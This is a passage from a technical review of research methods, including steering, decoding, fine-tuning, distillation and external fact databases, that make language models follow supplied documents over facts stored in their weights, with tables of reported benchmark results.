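| Qwen3-8B | 36.7% | 56.0% | 72% | 79% |
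| Gemma-2-9B | 52.6% | 65.4% | 71% | 88% |
| Mistral-7B | 45.8% | 60.2% | 81% | 86% |

Lou and colleagues took each model's vector from NQ-Swap and reused it unchanged on RGB, so the gains there suggest that the vectors aren't specific to one dataset. But the gains varied across datasets. With Llama, the same vector raised the rate of following the prompt from 30.0% to 53.3% on MemoTrap, which asks for unusual endings to familiar sayings, but only from 60.0% to 60.7% on CounterFact, a set of edited facts. On CRAG, where the retrieved web pages are long and often only partly relevant, the four models gained between one and three points, which could be due to chance with 500 questions.

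Much of the direction's effect may also come from a general tendency to respond to whatever text is present, rather than from a choice between two sources. Lou and colleagues made comparison vectors from passages that agreed with the model's memory and from irrelevant passages. On MemoTrap, the original vector raised the rate from 29.7% to 57.0%, but the comparison vectors also raised it, to 49.9% and 47.5%.

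The paper is also inconsistent. It defines negative coefficients as favouring the document, but its error analysis for RGB and the other complex tasks lists mistakes that positive coefficients corrected. This makes it hard to tell whether the gains on those tasks came from greater reliance on the supplied text.

Steering too strongly also breaks the output. On MacNoise, a set of questions with altered passages, Llama produced 1,047 valid replies without steering, 706 at α = −1.4 (the strength chosen for this test) and 147 at −1.6. At the chosen strengths, steering towards the document doesn't remove the model's memory. When there was no conflicting document, the steered models still gave 86–92% of the answers they had previously got right. So if a document lacks the answer, the model could still supply one from memory.

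Kuleshova and colleagues changed how their models used documents by enlarging the dark part of the vectors instead of adding a new vector. Enlarging it made both models follow contradicting documents more often, and shrinking it made them do so less often. For Llama-3.1-8B, the benefit peaked at a small enlargement and declined with larger ones.

### Heads that swap roles

In 2024, Jin and colleagues sorted attention heads into "context heads", which promote the answer in the document, and "memory heads", which promote the answer the model learned in training. If these roles were fixed, a developer could turn off the memory heads once and the model would then answer from its documents.

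Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, found that a head's role depends on the conflict. They turned off heads in the small model Gemma-2b, one at a time, and measured the effect on questions about capitals. When the prompt contained one false sentence, turning off any of four influential heads raised the probability of the document's answer by 0.11 to 0.18. When the prompt contained a coherent paragraph supporting the false answer, turning off two of the same heads lowered that probability by 0.13 and 0.17. A developer who used short statements to choose which heads to turn off would therefore make the model less faithful to some longer passages.

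Li and colleagues explain this with a simplified network of two layers, in which one head can both copy and recall. In their notation, C₁ sets how strongly the head attends to the word it could copy, and C₂ how strongly it attends to the subject of the question. C₃ and C₄ set how much the copied word and the remembered fact then add to the scores. The network gives the remembered answer if

exp(C₁) · C₃ < exp(C₂) · C₄,

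and copies otherwise. They also show, under simplifying assumptions, that ordinary training can produce such a head. In this network the attention head itself stores facts, so the division between copying heads and remembering feed-forward layers isn't strict.

Turning off many heads can also work less well than turning off a few. In one test, Li and colleagues tried to make a model give its remembered answer despite a coherent false paragraph. The probability of that answer rose from 0.03 to 0.12 with the best head turned off and to 0.24 with the best three, but was only 0.14 with the best ten. Turning off an early head changes the input to later ones, which may then behave differently.

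JuICE uses only attention heads whose effect was never harmful in any type of conflict tested, and it runs the model twice. The first run records these heads' normal outputs, and the second adds scaled copies of them. Because the copies come from the first run, they don't include changes caused by other corrections.

On five tests of whether a model follows its prompt, JuICE raised the average accuracy of Llama 3 8B from 43.4% to 66.8%, compared with 51.2% for CAD and 55.6% for the older method of removing attention heads. But most of the advantage came from tests on proverbs. On NQ-Swap, the only one of the five with factual documents, JuICE scored 35.3%, CAD 34.7%, and a plain instruction 33.4%. In later tests by Lou and colleagues, JuICE left Llama-3.1-8B's score on RGB unchanged and lowered Qwen3-8B's from 72% to 68.5%.

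Steering may avoid some of the trouble with individual heads because it acts on the running total, which combines all of them. Lou and colleagues found that a vector learned from single false sentences also worked on coherent paragraphs, even though heads swapped roles between the two. But their comparison did not include a strict instruction to use only the document. *Three Regimes* found that such an instruction made five newer models follow every false sentence, so it isn't clear how much steering would add.

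### Access to the model

Which of these methods a developer can use depends on how much of the model is open.

| Method | Access needed | Runs of the model per answer |
|---|---|---|
| CAD and its adaptive versions | Scores for the possible next tokens, with and without the document | Two |
| ParamMute | The weights, to disable layers and fine-tune | One |
| Lou and colleagues' steering | The vectors inside the network, to read and change them | One |
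| JuICE | The outputs of individual heads, to read and change them | Two |

CAD needs a model's token-level scores, which a company could supply without releasing the weights. But OpenAI's interface didn't expose these scores for GPT-5 mini or GPT-5.2, so Tao and Agrawal could not run CAD or their own method on either model. Steering and JuICE leave the stored weights unchanged, but the user must be able to alter the computation, which in practice means running an open model. Only the company that operates a closed commercial model could add any of these methods to it.

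## Training a model to follow the document

Decoding and steering methods must be applied each time the model generates an answer. A developer who has the weights can instead fine-tune the model once, on examples that reward answers taken from a document, and then run it normally. Choosing the examples is difficult because most documents agree with what the model has already learned.

### Why ordinary documents may not teach reading

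When a document and the model's weights both supply the answer "Budapest", training rewards reading and remembering equally. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this in *Better Answers, Weaker Evidence Control*. If every question in the training set comes with only one document, then for any model that answers by reading, there is another that looks only at the questions, gives the same answers and gets the same score. Their answers differ only when someone changes a document.

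They illustrate the problem with a model that has two influences, memory (u) and the document (v). The score for the remembered answer is u + v if the document supports it and u − v if the document supports a rival. The function σ converts the score into a probability. With invented numbers, the probability of the remembered answer might change as follows:

| | Document agrees with memory | Document contradicts memory |
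|---|---|---|
| Before training (u = 1, v = 2) | 95% | 27% |
| After training that strengthens memory (u = 2, v = 2) | 98% | 50% |
| After training that strengthens reading (u = 1, v = 3) | 98% | 12% |

If all the training documents agree with the model's memory, only the first column affects the training, and there the two outcomes are identical.

The remedy is to ask the same question again with a counterfactual document. A model that ignores documents gives the same answer both times, so it can be right at most half the time. When equal numbers of documents agree with and contradict the model's memory, the best value of u in the two-influence model is zero, which means that memory does not affect the answer.

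The proof shows only that training on ordinary documents doesn't rule out a model that ignores them. Such training may still teach a model to use them, especially when it doesn't already know the answers.

### DisentQA

Longpre and colleagues used their swapped names as training data as well as a test. Aharoni, Neeman and colleagues (2022), in *DisentQA*, added examples with no usable passage and trained T5 to give two answers, one from the passage and one from memory. This is how they turned one question from Natural Questions, about which country borders both Belarus and Romania, into four training examples:

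| Passage | Answer from the passage | Answer from memory |
|---|---|---|
| Original, listing Ukraine's neighbours | Ukraine | Ukraine |
| Edited, with "Brazil" in place of "Ukraine" | Brazil | Ukraine |
| None | Unanswerable | Ukraine |
| Random, about an Indian epic | Unanswerable | Ukraine |

The training set had 85,540 examples of each type except the edited one, which had 30,653. To see what each type contributed, Aharoni and colleagues also trained versions that gave only the answer from the passage. The table shows the results for the largest T5, with 11 billion weights.

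| Training examples | Correct on original passages | Correct on edited passages | Abstained on random passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original only | 79.3% | 66.8% | not tested |
| Original and edited | 80.7% | 79.6% | not tested |
| Original and unanswerable | 80.8% | 69.3% | 27.7% |
| All types | 78.3% | 85.0% | 99.3% |

Training on both edited and unanswerable examples works better than training on either alone. The version in the third row was trained on 85,540 random passages marked "unanswerable", but it still answered most questions paired with a random passage. Adding edited passages to the training data almost eliminated these answers. Random passages are an easy test of abstention, though. For a question about Ukraine's neighbours, an article about Ukraine that doesn't mention them would be a harder test, and closer to what a retriever returns.

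The two-answer version did about as well when trained on all the types, and software could compare its two answers to detect a knowledge conflict. But the passage can still affect the answer "from memory". When asked to name a man on *Keeping Up with the Kardashians*, the model gave Scott Disick as its remembered answer after a passage about Jonathan Cheban, and Kanye West after the same passage with Cheban's name replaced by Jason Momoa's. Both remembered answers are right, but an answer that came only from the weights would have stayed the same.

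A passage in which Brazil borders Poland is also internally inconsistent in the way that Xie and colleagues criticised in name swaps. Language models can now write whole counterfactual passages cheaply. In *Instruction Tuning with and without Context*, Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to generate a plausible wrong answer and a supporting passage of about 100 words in the style of Wikipedia. They then had GPT-4o pick, in a fresh session, the answer that the passage supported, and kept the example only if it picked the invented one. This produced 29,000 examples for $77.83.

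### Pairs of faithful and stubborn answers

Ordinary fine-tuning raises the probability of a good answer but doesn't directly penalise the remembered answer a model might give instead. *Context-DPO* (Bi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) therefore trained models on pairs of answers, one faithful to a counterfactual document and one that repeats the facts the model probably remembers.

They built ConFiQA, the benchmark on which Huang and colleagues later tested ParamMute, for this purpose. It has 18,000 questions based on Wikidata facts about popular subjects. GPT-4 wrote a description containing each true fact, and a program then replaced the answer and its aliases with another answer of the same type. A third of the questions depend on a single fact, and the rest on a chain of two to four. In one example, the documents describe the English footballer Bobby Moore as American and Željko Komšić as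 the president of the United States. The question asks for the head of state of Moore's country of citizenship. A model that follows the documents will answer Komšić, while one that relies on what it learned in training will answer Charles III.

The training method is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which developers commonly use to fit models to human preferences. For a prompt x with a faithful answer y_f and a stubborn answer y_s, the loss is

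−log σ( β log [π(y_f | x) / π₀(y_f | x)] − β log [π(y_s | x) / π₀(y_s | x)] ),

where π is the probability under the model in training and π₀ the probability under a frozen copy of the original. At the start both ratios are 1 and the loss is log 2. It falls as the faithful answer gains probability relative to the stubborn one. The constant β controls how far the model may drift from the original.

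The table gives the share of single-fact questions on which each model followed the document.

| Model | Before training | Fine-tuned on faithful answers | Context-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 61.5% | 63.2% | 92.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 35.8% | 36.9% | 69.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 39.3% | 39.4% | 78.6% |
| Qwen2 7B | 24.0% | 24.8% | 74.3% |

The gains from Context-DPO are large, but the scores in the middle column are suspiciously low. In the ParamMute study, fine-tuning without preference pairs brought Llama 3 8B to 82.0% on the same kind of question. Scoring differences can hardly explain a gap that wide. Bi and colleagues may have trained their comparison model too little. If so, the table doesn't show that preference pairs are necessary.

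Longer chains remained difficult. When every fact in the chain was false, Context-DPO raised Llama 3 8B's score from 21.7% to 48.9%, so the model still failed on about half of these questions.

Counterfactual training data also introduce a new imbalance, because every document contradicts what the model is likely to remember. The model could lower its loss partly by learning to avoid remembered answers, and a test using only counterfactual documents wouldn't reveal this. Anyone who trains on such documents should therefore also test the model on unedited ones.

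### CopyPasteLLM

*RAGTruth* is a collection of model answers in which annotators marked the words that the supplied passages didn't support. The models that copied more from the passages had fewer such words, though the comparison covers only six models. This result led Long, Wu and colleagues to train a model, CopyPasteLLM, to reuse the source's own wording. They described it in *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations* (2025) and presented it at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026.

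They measure copying in two ways. If an answer has n tokens and contains copied fragments of lengths f₁, f₂, …, then

coverage = (f₁ + f₂ + …) / n and density = (f₁² + f₂² + …) / n.

High density indicates long quotations. A 20-word answer that copies ten words in one run has a coverage of 0.5 and a density of 5. If the ten copied words are scattered singly through the answer, coverage is still 0.5 but density falls to 0.5.

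The training data came from 365 questions with passages. DeepSeek-V3 generated six answers to each question, three from ordinary prompts and three from prompts that required copying from the passages. One copying prompt allowed the model only to select and reorder sentences, another also allowed short linking phrases, and the third had a reviewer send drafts back until they copied enough. Programs filtered the answers for support, copying, relevance and fluency, and a judging model ranked those that passed.

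When the correct answer was known, Long and colleagues added it to the end of the best copying response and added wrong answers to the others. This gave about five preference pairs per question, which they used for DPO.

The table compares the result with Context-DPO on multiple-choice versions of two tests. FaithEval pairs science questions with passages that support a false answer.

| Model and method | FaithEval | ConFiQA, one false fact | ConFiQA, every fact in the chain false |
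|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, Context-DPO | 80.2% | 88.9% | 92.1% |
| Llama 3 8B, CopyPasteLLM | 92.8% | 83.6% | 86.8% |
| Mistral 7B, Context-DPO | 77.1% | 84.8% | 80.4% |
| Mistral 7B, CopyPasteLLM | 89.3% | 84.4% | 82.5% |

CopyPasteLLM and Context-DPO each had an advantage on one test because they had trained on data from it. CopyPasteLLM took 241 of its 365 training questions from FaithEval, and the test used FaithEval's other 759 questions. Context-DPO had trained on ConFiQA. CopyPasteLLM's ConFiQA scores are therefore the better evidence that its training carries over to new data. It nearly matched or beat Context-DPO there with Mistral and trailed by about five points with Llama. ParamMute scored 74.4% and 81.4% on the same two ConFiQA tests with Llama 3 8B.

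Long and colleagues also advertise a gain of 24.5 points on FaithEval. That figure is for Llama 3.1 8B, where they had no other fine-tuned model for comparison. The runner-up was CoCoLex, a decoding method.

CoCoLex shows that a model can copy from the document without answering the question. CoCoLex responses had a coverage of 0.99 and a density of 50, compared with 0.84 and 10.5 for CopyPasteLLM, so they reproduced long stretches of the passage. Yet with Llama 3 8B, only 17.9% of CoCoLex's FaithEval responses contained the expected answer.

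When Long and colleagues left the copying responses out of the training data, accuracy fell. Leaving out the step that adds correct and wrong answers to the responses also lowered accuracy on ConFiQA, often close to the untrained model's level. Without that step, the model might mention the right name in its reasoning and then fail to choose it.

CopyPasteLLM also raised accuracy on unedited documents, from 84.5% to 94.4% on ConFiQA questions that need several facts, averaged over three models. The training had therefore not just taught the models to reject whatever they remembered.

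The benefit depended on how plainly the document stated the answer, since a model has nothing suitable to copy if no sentence settles the question. PubMedQA contains questions about medical abstracts and records whether two experts agreed on each answer at once or had to negotiate. On questions where the experts agreed at once, training raised Llama 3 8B's score from 75.5% with an ordinary prompt to 86.9%. Where they had to negotiate, its score rose only from 48.9% to 51.3%, and Llama 3.1 8B's fell slightly.

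### Tuning with and without documents

Developers usually mix examples with and without documents in instruction tuning, the step that turns a base model into an instruct model. Lee and colleagues separated them by training two versions each of Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on the same 29,000 examples, one with a relevant passage in each example and one without.

With passages supplied at test time, the versions trained with passages scored an average of 5.5 points higher than the other versions across 11 question sets. The gain was larger on a variant of Natural Questions with counterfactual passages, where the three models' average score rose from 57.7% to 72.8%. While writing answers to Natural Questions, the version trained with passages attended most to the passage for 60.6% of tokens, compared with 23.6% for the other version.

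The training passages in this experiment were not counterfactual. Real documents can therefore teach a model to read, even though they can't guarantee it.

Lee and colleagues computed the loss only on the response, so the model was never trained to predict the passage. When they included the passage in the loss for Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy on the counterfactual questions fell from 72.3% to 47.0% in the main experiment, which put passages next to the sentences they supported, and from 72.1% to 33.6% when passages were placed in the request. Lee and colleagues suggest that predicting the passage makes the model store its facts, while predicting only the response teaches it to use the passage.

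A related experiment compared two models trained on the same false answers, one with invented passages containing those answers and one without. The model trained without the passages memorised many of the false answers and forgot more of what it had known than the other model did. This is reassuring for anyone who wants to train on counterfactual documents, since a model seems less likely to memorise false facts when it can read them in the passage.

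The versions trained with passages did worse on questions without them. This is acceptable in a context-only system, which should abstain when it has no passage, but a general assistant has to handle both kinds of question. Lee and colleagues tried two solutions. One was to train a single model on a mix of examples with and without passages, which worked best at about half and half. The other was to keep two models and send questions that came with a document to the model trained with passages, and all other questions to the model trained without them.

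Over nine datasets, with and without passages, the two-model system averaged 56.7% and the mixed model 55.6%. Raising the share of training examples with passages improved the mixed model's answers from documents but made its closed-book answers somewhat worse, because one set of weights had to handle both tasks. Using two models avoids that compromise. The advantage is small, but it appeared again (54.5% against 53.0%) when Lee and colleagues trained only small add-on sets of weights for a shared model, which requires storing fewer weights than two complete models.

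The choice between the models depends only on whether a document is present. So a question with an irrelevant document goes to the model trained with passages, which has to detect that the answer is missing.

### Distillation and evidence bypass

The clearest evidence that better answers can hide worse reading comes from distillation, which trains a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher". In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own answer and the teacher supplies its probabilities for the next token at each point. If the student gives token w the probability p(w) and the teacher gives it r(w), the loss at that point is

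Σ_w p(w) log [p(w) / r(w)],

averaged over the answer. It is zero when the two agree, and large when the student favours tokens that the teacher considers unlikely. Because the student does the writing, the teacher corrects it in situations it actually gets into, such as after it has started towards a remembered answer.

Xu and colleagues applied this method to questions about scientific papers. The student was Qwen3-4B-Base, and the teacher was a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Their main dataset, QASPER, has 5,049 questions about 1,585 papers on language processing. For the test, they changed the one fact that determined the answer and updated every mention that depended on it. For example, "improves calibration" might become "worsens calibration". People reviewed each pair of documents before the models answered.

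Xu and colleagues call it evidence bypass when a student answers correctly from the original paper and then gives the same answer after the edit. They also deleted the evidence to see whether the student would abstain, and checked whether the cited passages supported each claim in its reasoning. The table gives the results on QASPER, with the bypass rate in the third column of figures.

| Training | Correct on original papers | Correct on edited papers | Kept the old answer | Abstained when evidence was deleted | Claims with support |
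|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.0% | 44.5% | 20.1% | 22.0% | 69.8% |
| Fine-tuning on answers | 50.2% | 43.8% | 23.7% | 19.2% | 67.5% |
| Fine-tuning on the teacher's reasoning | 51.4% | 42.3% | 29.6% | 16.0% | 64.2% |
| On-policy distillation | 52.4% | 39.2% | 35.8% | 14.4% | 57.0% |
| Distillation with paired documents | 51.9% | 42.7% | 25.9% | 19.1% | 65.4% |

Ordinary on-policy distillation has the best score in the first column of figures and the worst in every other column, so a developer who looked only at the first would choose it. The bypass rates cover only the questions each student got right on the original papers, and distillation increased the number of correct answers. As a share of all questions, bypass rose from about 10% to about 19%.

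When Xu and colleagues paraphrased the evidence without changing its meaning, distillation still raised accuracy, from 48.7% to 51.9%, so the student had not simply become sensitive to any change in the text. Experts who didn't know which model had written the claims also found more errors after distillation (38.3%, up from 28.5%).

Distillation increased bypass most on questions where the student already favoured the original answer. Xu and colleagues measured that preference before training, without a document, and sorted the questions by its strength. Bypass rose from 12% to 17% in the quarter with the weakest preference and from 29% to 49% in the quarter with the strongest. This fits the two-influence model, in which training on documents that agree with memory can strengthen the influence of memory as easily as the influence of reading.

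All the student models were tested with a strict instruction to use only the document and abstain if the evidence was missing. A similar instruction worked every time with the single false sentences in *Three Regimes*. Here, even the untrained student kept a fifth of its old answers and abstained on fewer than a quarter of the papers with deleted evidence. The difference may be because a full paper is harder to read than one sentence, or because the student was a small base model.

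### Training on two versions of a document

For the last row of the table, Xu and colleagues gave the student each question twice, once with the original document and once with an edited one. The teacher supplied its probabilities for both answers. They also added a penalty based on s(a | x), the average log-probability per token that the student gives to answer a for the question and document x. If x⁰ and x¹ contain the two versions of the document, and a⁰ and a¹ are the answers they support, the penalty is

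max(0, m − s(a⁰ | x⁰) + s(a¹ | x⁰)) + max(0, m − s(a¹ | x¹) + s(a⁰ | x¹)).

The loss reaches zero only when, for each document, the model scores that document's answer above the other by at least the margin m, set to 0.2. A model that ignores the documents can't achieve this, because it ranks the two answers the same way whichever document it is given.

This raised accuracy on edited papers by 3.5 points over ordinary distillation, recovering 66% of the loss, and kept 85% of the gain on original papers. It also reduced bypass to 35% on the questions where the student's initial preference was strongest. But the student still did worse on edited papers, abstention and support for its claims than it had before any distillation.

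The penalty was necessary for the gain on edited papers. Distillation on both versions without the penalty cut bypass from 35.8% to 27.2%, but accuracy on edited papers fell from 39.2% to 38.5%. The student gave fewer of its old answers but no more of the correct new ones, which would have looked like progress if measured by a memorisation ratio. Plain fine-tuning on the correct answers to both versions, without a teacher, reached 42.0% on edited papers. This was almost as good as the full method, though it gained less on the original papers.

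Xu and colleagues got their best results by showing the teacher the exact passage containing the answer. The student then reached 60.6% on original papers and 52.6% on edited ones, and bypass fell to 14.8%. The student trained only on original papers and never received this help. Xu and colleagues treat the result as an upper reference point because it requires someone to mark the evidence in the training documents. But their method for creating edited documents also starts from marked evidence, so a developer who can produce the paired documents could probably show the teacher the evidence too.

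The pattern was weaker but still present on PeerQA, a set of 579 questions from peer reviews, and with a student of 1.7 billion weights. Across the four combinations of dataset and student, paired documents recovered 54–66% of the loss on edited papers. But the largest student tested had only 4 billion weights, all the models came from the Qwen3 family, and the work is a single preprint. Larger students may use documents better to begin with, or they may have stronger memorized knowledge for distillation to reinforce.

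## Keeping facts out of the weights

Fine-tuning can make a model rely less on remembered facts, but the facts stay in its weights. A more radical design prevents the model from learning them. Cohen and colleagues replaced names with placeholders before training, and their small models could still answer from a supplied text. Another approach keeps the names in the training text but gives the model somewhere to look up facts about them.

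### Moving facts into a database

*Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (Zhao, Zalouk et al., 2025) describes models trained to query a database while generating text. The team now calls them Limited Memory Language Models (LMLMs). The weights are meant to hold common knowledge, such as that everyone has a mother and a place of birth. The database holds specific facts, such as the names of Napoleon's mother and birthplace.

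The method starts by marking facts in the training text, about 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia. GPT-4o marked a small sample of passages, recording each fact as an entity, a relation and a value, such as (Napoleon, birth date) → August 15, 1769. GPT-4o had each whole passage as input, so it sometimes marked lookups that were hard to predict from the preceding text alone. A second model filtered out the least predictable ones. A third model, trained on the filtered sample, marked the rest of the corpus, producing a database of 54.6 million entries.

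The marking also adds a lookup to the training text, just before the words that state the fact. In simplified notation:

Napoleon was born on [Napoleon, birth date → August 15, 1769] August 15, 1769.

The model then learns to predict the next token as usual, except that the loss leaves out the returned values:

L(θ) = −Σ_{t ∉ V} log p_θ(x_t | x₁, …, x_{t−1}),

where V contains the positions of those values and of the marker that closes each lookup. The model therefore gains nothing by guessing the date inside the brackets. The loss does count the second copy of the date, but by then the first copy is in the context, so the model only has to copy it. The loss also counts the entity and the relation, which teaches the model when to look something up and what to ask for.

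The trained model can start a lookup at any point in its output by producing a special marker, followed by an entity and a relation. Software then searches the database for the entry closest in meaning and inserts that entry's value, and the model continues writing.

### What the models gained and what they still remembered

The LMLMs had between 124 million and 382 million weights, which is tiny by current standards. For comparison, Zhao and colleagues trained an ordinary model of each design on the same text. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the average −log p per token. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Not counting the tokens in the lookups, the LMLMs' perplexity was on average 1.98 points lower than the ordinary models'.

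Factual accuracy improved more clearly. FactScore measures the share of claims in model-written biographies that a trusted source supports. The largest LMLM scored 31.9%, compared with 14.0% for its ordinary counterpart and 34.0% for Llama 2 7B, which has about 18 times as many weights. On T-REx, a test of completing factual statements, the LMLM scored 58.1% and the ordinary model 52.0%.

More than two thirds of the LMLM's biographical claims still lacked support, and its biography of the Japanese footballer Ko Itakura shows why. The ordinary model described "Ko Itakura" as a pop album, while the LMLM looked up his position, birthplace and date of birth. But the LMLM also wrote, without a lookup, that he had played baseball until an exhibition match changed his mind. When it queried the database for the year he joined a club, the database returned the club's name, and the model generated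 a year itself.

Zhao and colleagues turned off the database to find out how many facts the weights still held. The largest model's FactScore fell to 12.8%, slightly below the ordinary model's, but its T-REx score fell only to 38.5%, about three quarters of the ordinary model's. Some of its correct T-REx answers may have been guesses or facts that nobody had marked for removal, but the training had still reduced memorisation without eliminating it.

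### Deleting an entry

An operator can remove a fact from an LMLM by deleting its database entry. Zhao and colleagues tested this on TOFU, a set of questions about 200 invented authors. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B to look up the answers, then deleted the entries for 5% of the data. A statistical test could not distinguish the resulting model from one that had never trained on the deleted authors, and performance on other questions did not drop. By contrast, NPO, a method that retrains the model to forget, reduced general performance.

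Invented authors are an easy case for deletion because nothing else in the training data mentions them. A real fact might survive in an unmarked sentence or be inferred from other database entries. If someone deleted the entry for Kazakhstan's capital, another entry might still place the country's parliament in Astana.

A model can also pass this test without abstaining. The test only requires the LMLM to behave like a model that has never encountered an author, and such a model may well invent an answer. In the biography test, the software inserted the word "unknown" when it found no close match, but Zhao and colleagues had not trained the model to respond to it.

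### A database without fixed relations

An LMLM has to express every lookup as an entity and a relation, and many facts don't fit that form. *CO-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. The model produces a single marker, and the vector the network has computed at that point serves as the query. The database contains short passages taken directly from documents, each with a vector as its key and a link to its source. Software inserts the passage whose key is closest to the query.

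For training, a separate model writes a question for each marked fact, such as "Where was Napoleon born?" Co-LMLM computes a vector f at the point in the document where the fact is needed and a vector q for the question. Training brings matching pairs together. For fact i, one half of the loss is

−log [ exp(f_i · q_i / τ) / Σ_k exp(f_i · q_k / τ) ],

where the sum covers all the questions in the same training batch and the constant τ controls how sharply the loss separates them. The loss is low when f_i is much closer to its own question than to the others. The other half compares each question with all the facts in the same way. Training adds the average of the two halves, multiplied by 0.25, to the next-token loss, which again leaves out the inserted facts.

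Feldman and colleagues trained models with 135 million and 360 million weights. The Wikipedia index had about 240 million entries, roughly one for every dozen tokens of text. An improved version of the original LMLM had 145 million entries. On articles from Simple English Wikipedia, perplexity fell from 14.4 to 11.8 for the smaller model and from 14.0 to 10.5 for the larger one. These figures exclude the model's uncertainty about when to start a lookup, but a stricter calculation gave the same ranking.

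The table gives scores in percent for the 360-million-parameter models trained on Wikipedia. The PopQA questions here cover only rarely viewed subjects, and SimpleQA consists of deliberately difficult factual questions.

| Model | TriviaQA | PopQA | SimpleQA | T-REx | FactScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.5 | 16.2 | 0.3 | 46.3 | 10.0 |
| LMLM, improved version | 15.6 | 26.6 | 5.6 | 47.4 | 22.9 |
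| Co-LMLM | 31.4 | 46.5 | 21.2 | 47.4 | 34.2 |
| Co-LMLM, lookups disabled | 6.0 | 13.5 | 0.7 | 27.4 | 18.7 |

Co-LMLM did much better than the older design on everything except T-REx. With lookups disabled, it lost most of its advantage, though it still beat the ordinary model on FactScore. That may be because it made vaguer claims, which are easier to support.

A version of Co-LMLM trained on 90 billion tokens of educational web text scored 21.7% on SimpleQA. Feldman and colleagues note that this is similar to GPT-4o mini's score and higher than Claude Sonnet 4.5's. But SimpleQA is designed to measure what models can recall without looking anything up, and Co-LMLM could use a database of 240 million entries. The comparison shows that a database helps a small model, not that the small model itself stores more facts.

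The model failed more often at finding the right entry than at using it. In a sample of 100 PopQA questions, the web-trained version made 45 errors. It retrieved the wrong text in 32 cases, did not look up the relevant fact in 12, and misused a correct result in one. When asked who wrote *Rage*, it retrieved Bob Woodward, but the question was about Jonathan Kellerman's book of the same name. Forcing a lookup before every answer corrected 101 of the 1,399 PopQA answers but made 63 correct ones wrong.

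A developer could in principle use Co-LMLM for context-only grounding by indexing a client's documents instead of Wikipedia. This would only require marking the facts in them and running the model over the text once. But when no entry is similar enough to the query, Co-LMLM reverts to ordinary generation and answers from its weights. This improves its accuracy, but context-only grounding requires it to abstain in such cases. Feldman and colleagues also tested deleted entries but not counterfactual ones, so their results don't show how reliably the model would follow an entry that contradicts a fact still stored in its weights.

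### A small model that reasons

If a database holds the facts, the model might need far fewer weights and could use them mainly for reading and reasoning. Two recent projects support parts of this idea, though neither removed facts from its model.

*HRM-Text* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained a model with 1 billion weights on 40 billion unique tokens for about $1,500. The network passes its vectors through the same two modules several times before it predicts a token, which gives it more computation without more weights. It scored 84.5% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The other open models in the comparison had up to 7 billion weights, and the best of them scored 78.9%. On MMLU, which depends more on knowledge, it scored 60.7%, lower than several of the others.

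HRM-Text's score on DROP is more relevant to context-only grounding, because DROP's questions require reasoning about a supplied passage. HRM-Text scored 82.2%, while Olmo 3 7B scored 71.5%. Some test questions overlapped with the training data, but HRM-Text still scored 81.1% on those that didn't.

Much of that result came from the training method. The same network scored 42.7% on DROP when the loss covered both the request and the response, and 62.4% when it covered only the response. Letting each word in the request draw on later words in the request as well as earlier ones then raised the score to 82.2%. The first gain fits the earlier finding that models use passages better if they aren't trained to predict them.

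Wang and colleagues see these results as a reason to build systems that combine a compact reasoning model with a separate store of facts, but they leave that to future work. HRM-Text has no retrieval or external memory, and its training data included rewritten Wikipedia articles. All its training examples were requests with responses, much like the test questions, which may have given it an advantage over models trained mostly on raw text.

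FLYBY does use outside knowledge. Lee, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When Thinking Is Not Enough*, trained ordinary Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion weights to reason about a problem and ask a stronger model when they lack information. The stronger model sees only that question, not the original problem, so the small model can't simply hand over the whole task. Training rewards correct answers, but less when they cost more to produce.

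The test of FLYBY used 1,158 problems that the original 4-billion-parameter model solved in at most a quarter of its attempts. The table shows the share that each system solved at least once in eight attempts.

| System | Solved | Cost of eight attempts, in thousandths of a dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 21.2% | 10.6 |
| Qwen3-4B trained to retrieve documents | 25.8% | 8.4, excluding retrieval |
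| Qwen3-14B | 41.6% | 20.4 |
| FLYBY-4B | 46.0% | 7.4 |
| FLYBY-8B | 51.8% | 14.8 |

FLYBY-4B did better than a model more than three times its size and cost less to run. But a single attempt succeeded only 16.9% of the time, so a user who needs one reliable answer would benefit much less than the table suggests. The system also gets its outside knowledge from the weights of other models, like the teacher in Evolve. The version that retrieved documents instead improved much less over the original model.

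Another of the project's findings counts against making the reasoning model very small. Lee and colleagues inserted hints into failed attempts at mathematics and science problems, giving relevant information but not the answer. These hints helped much more than telling the model to check its work, but larger models generally benefited more from them, in both the Qwen3 and Gemma 4 families. Smaller models know less and are also worse at using information they are given, so moving facts out of the weights doesn't remove every reason to have a large model.

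### Reading about a subject missing from training

The evidence so far suggests that a model can understand documents about a subject it never learned in training. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) filtered text about a hazardous area of biology out of their models' training data. The models lacked that knowledge when they answered from memory, but they could still use the information when it appeared in the context.

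This is a weakness for the experiment's safety purpose, because a user with the right documents can get around the filter, but it is what a developer wants for context-only grounding. The experiment shows that a model can do without knowledge of the specific subject. It doesn't show that a model can also do without background knowledge, because the models had presumably learned plenty of general science from the remaining text.

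Co-LMLM provides similar evidence for individual facts. When Feldman and colleagues gave the web-trained version four retrieved Wikipedia passages in addition to its own lookups, its T-REx score rose from 54.5% to 86.5%. An ordinary model trained on the same text scored 86.4% with the passages. Training Co-LMLM to rely on a database for facts had not made it worse at finding them in a passage, at least for short statements whose missing word was often in the retrieved text.

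### Which facts can be detached

Whether a fact can be kept out of the weights depends on what the model needs it for. A reader who has never heard of Ajaccio can still understand "Napoleon was born in Ajaccio", or the same sentence with another unfamiliar town, but must know what being born means and that it happens in one place. Zhao and colleagues use this difference to separate common from specific knowledge. They stress that the distinction doesn't depend on frequency alone, because common knowledge is useful in many contexts, while a birthplace is rarely useful outside sentences about that person.

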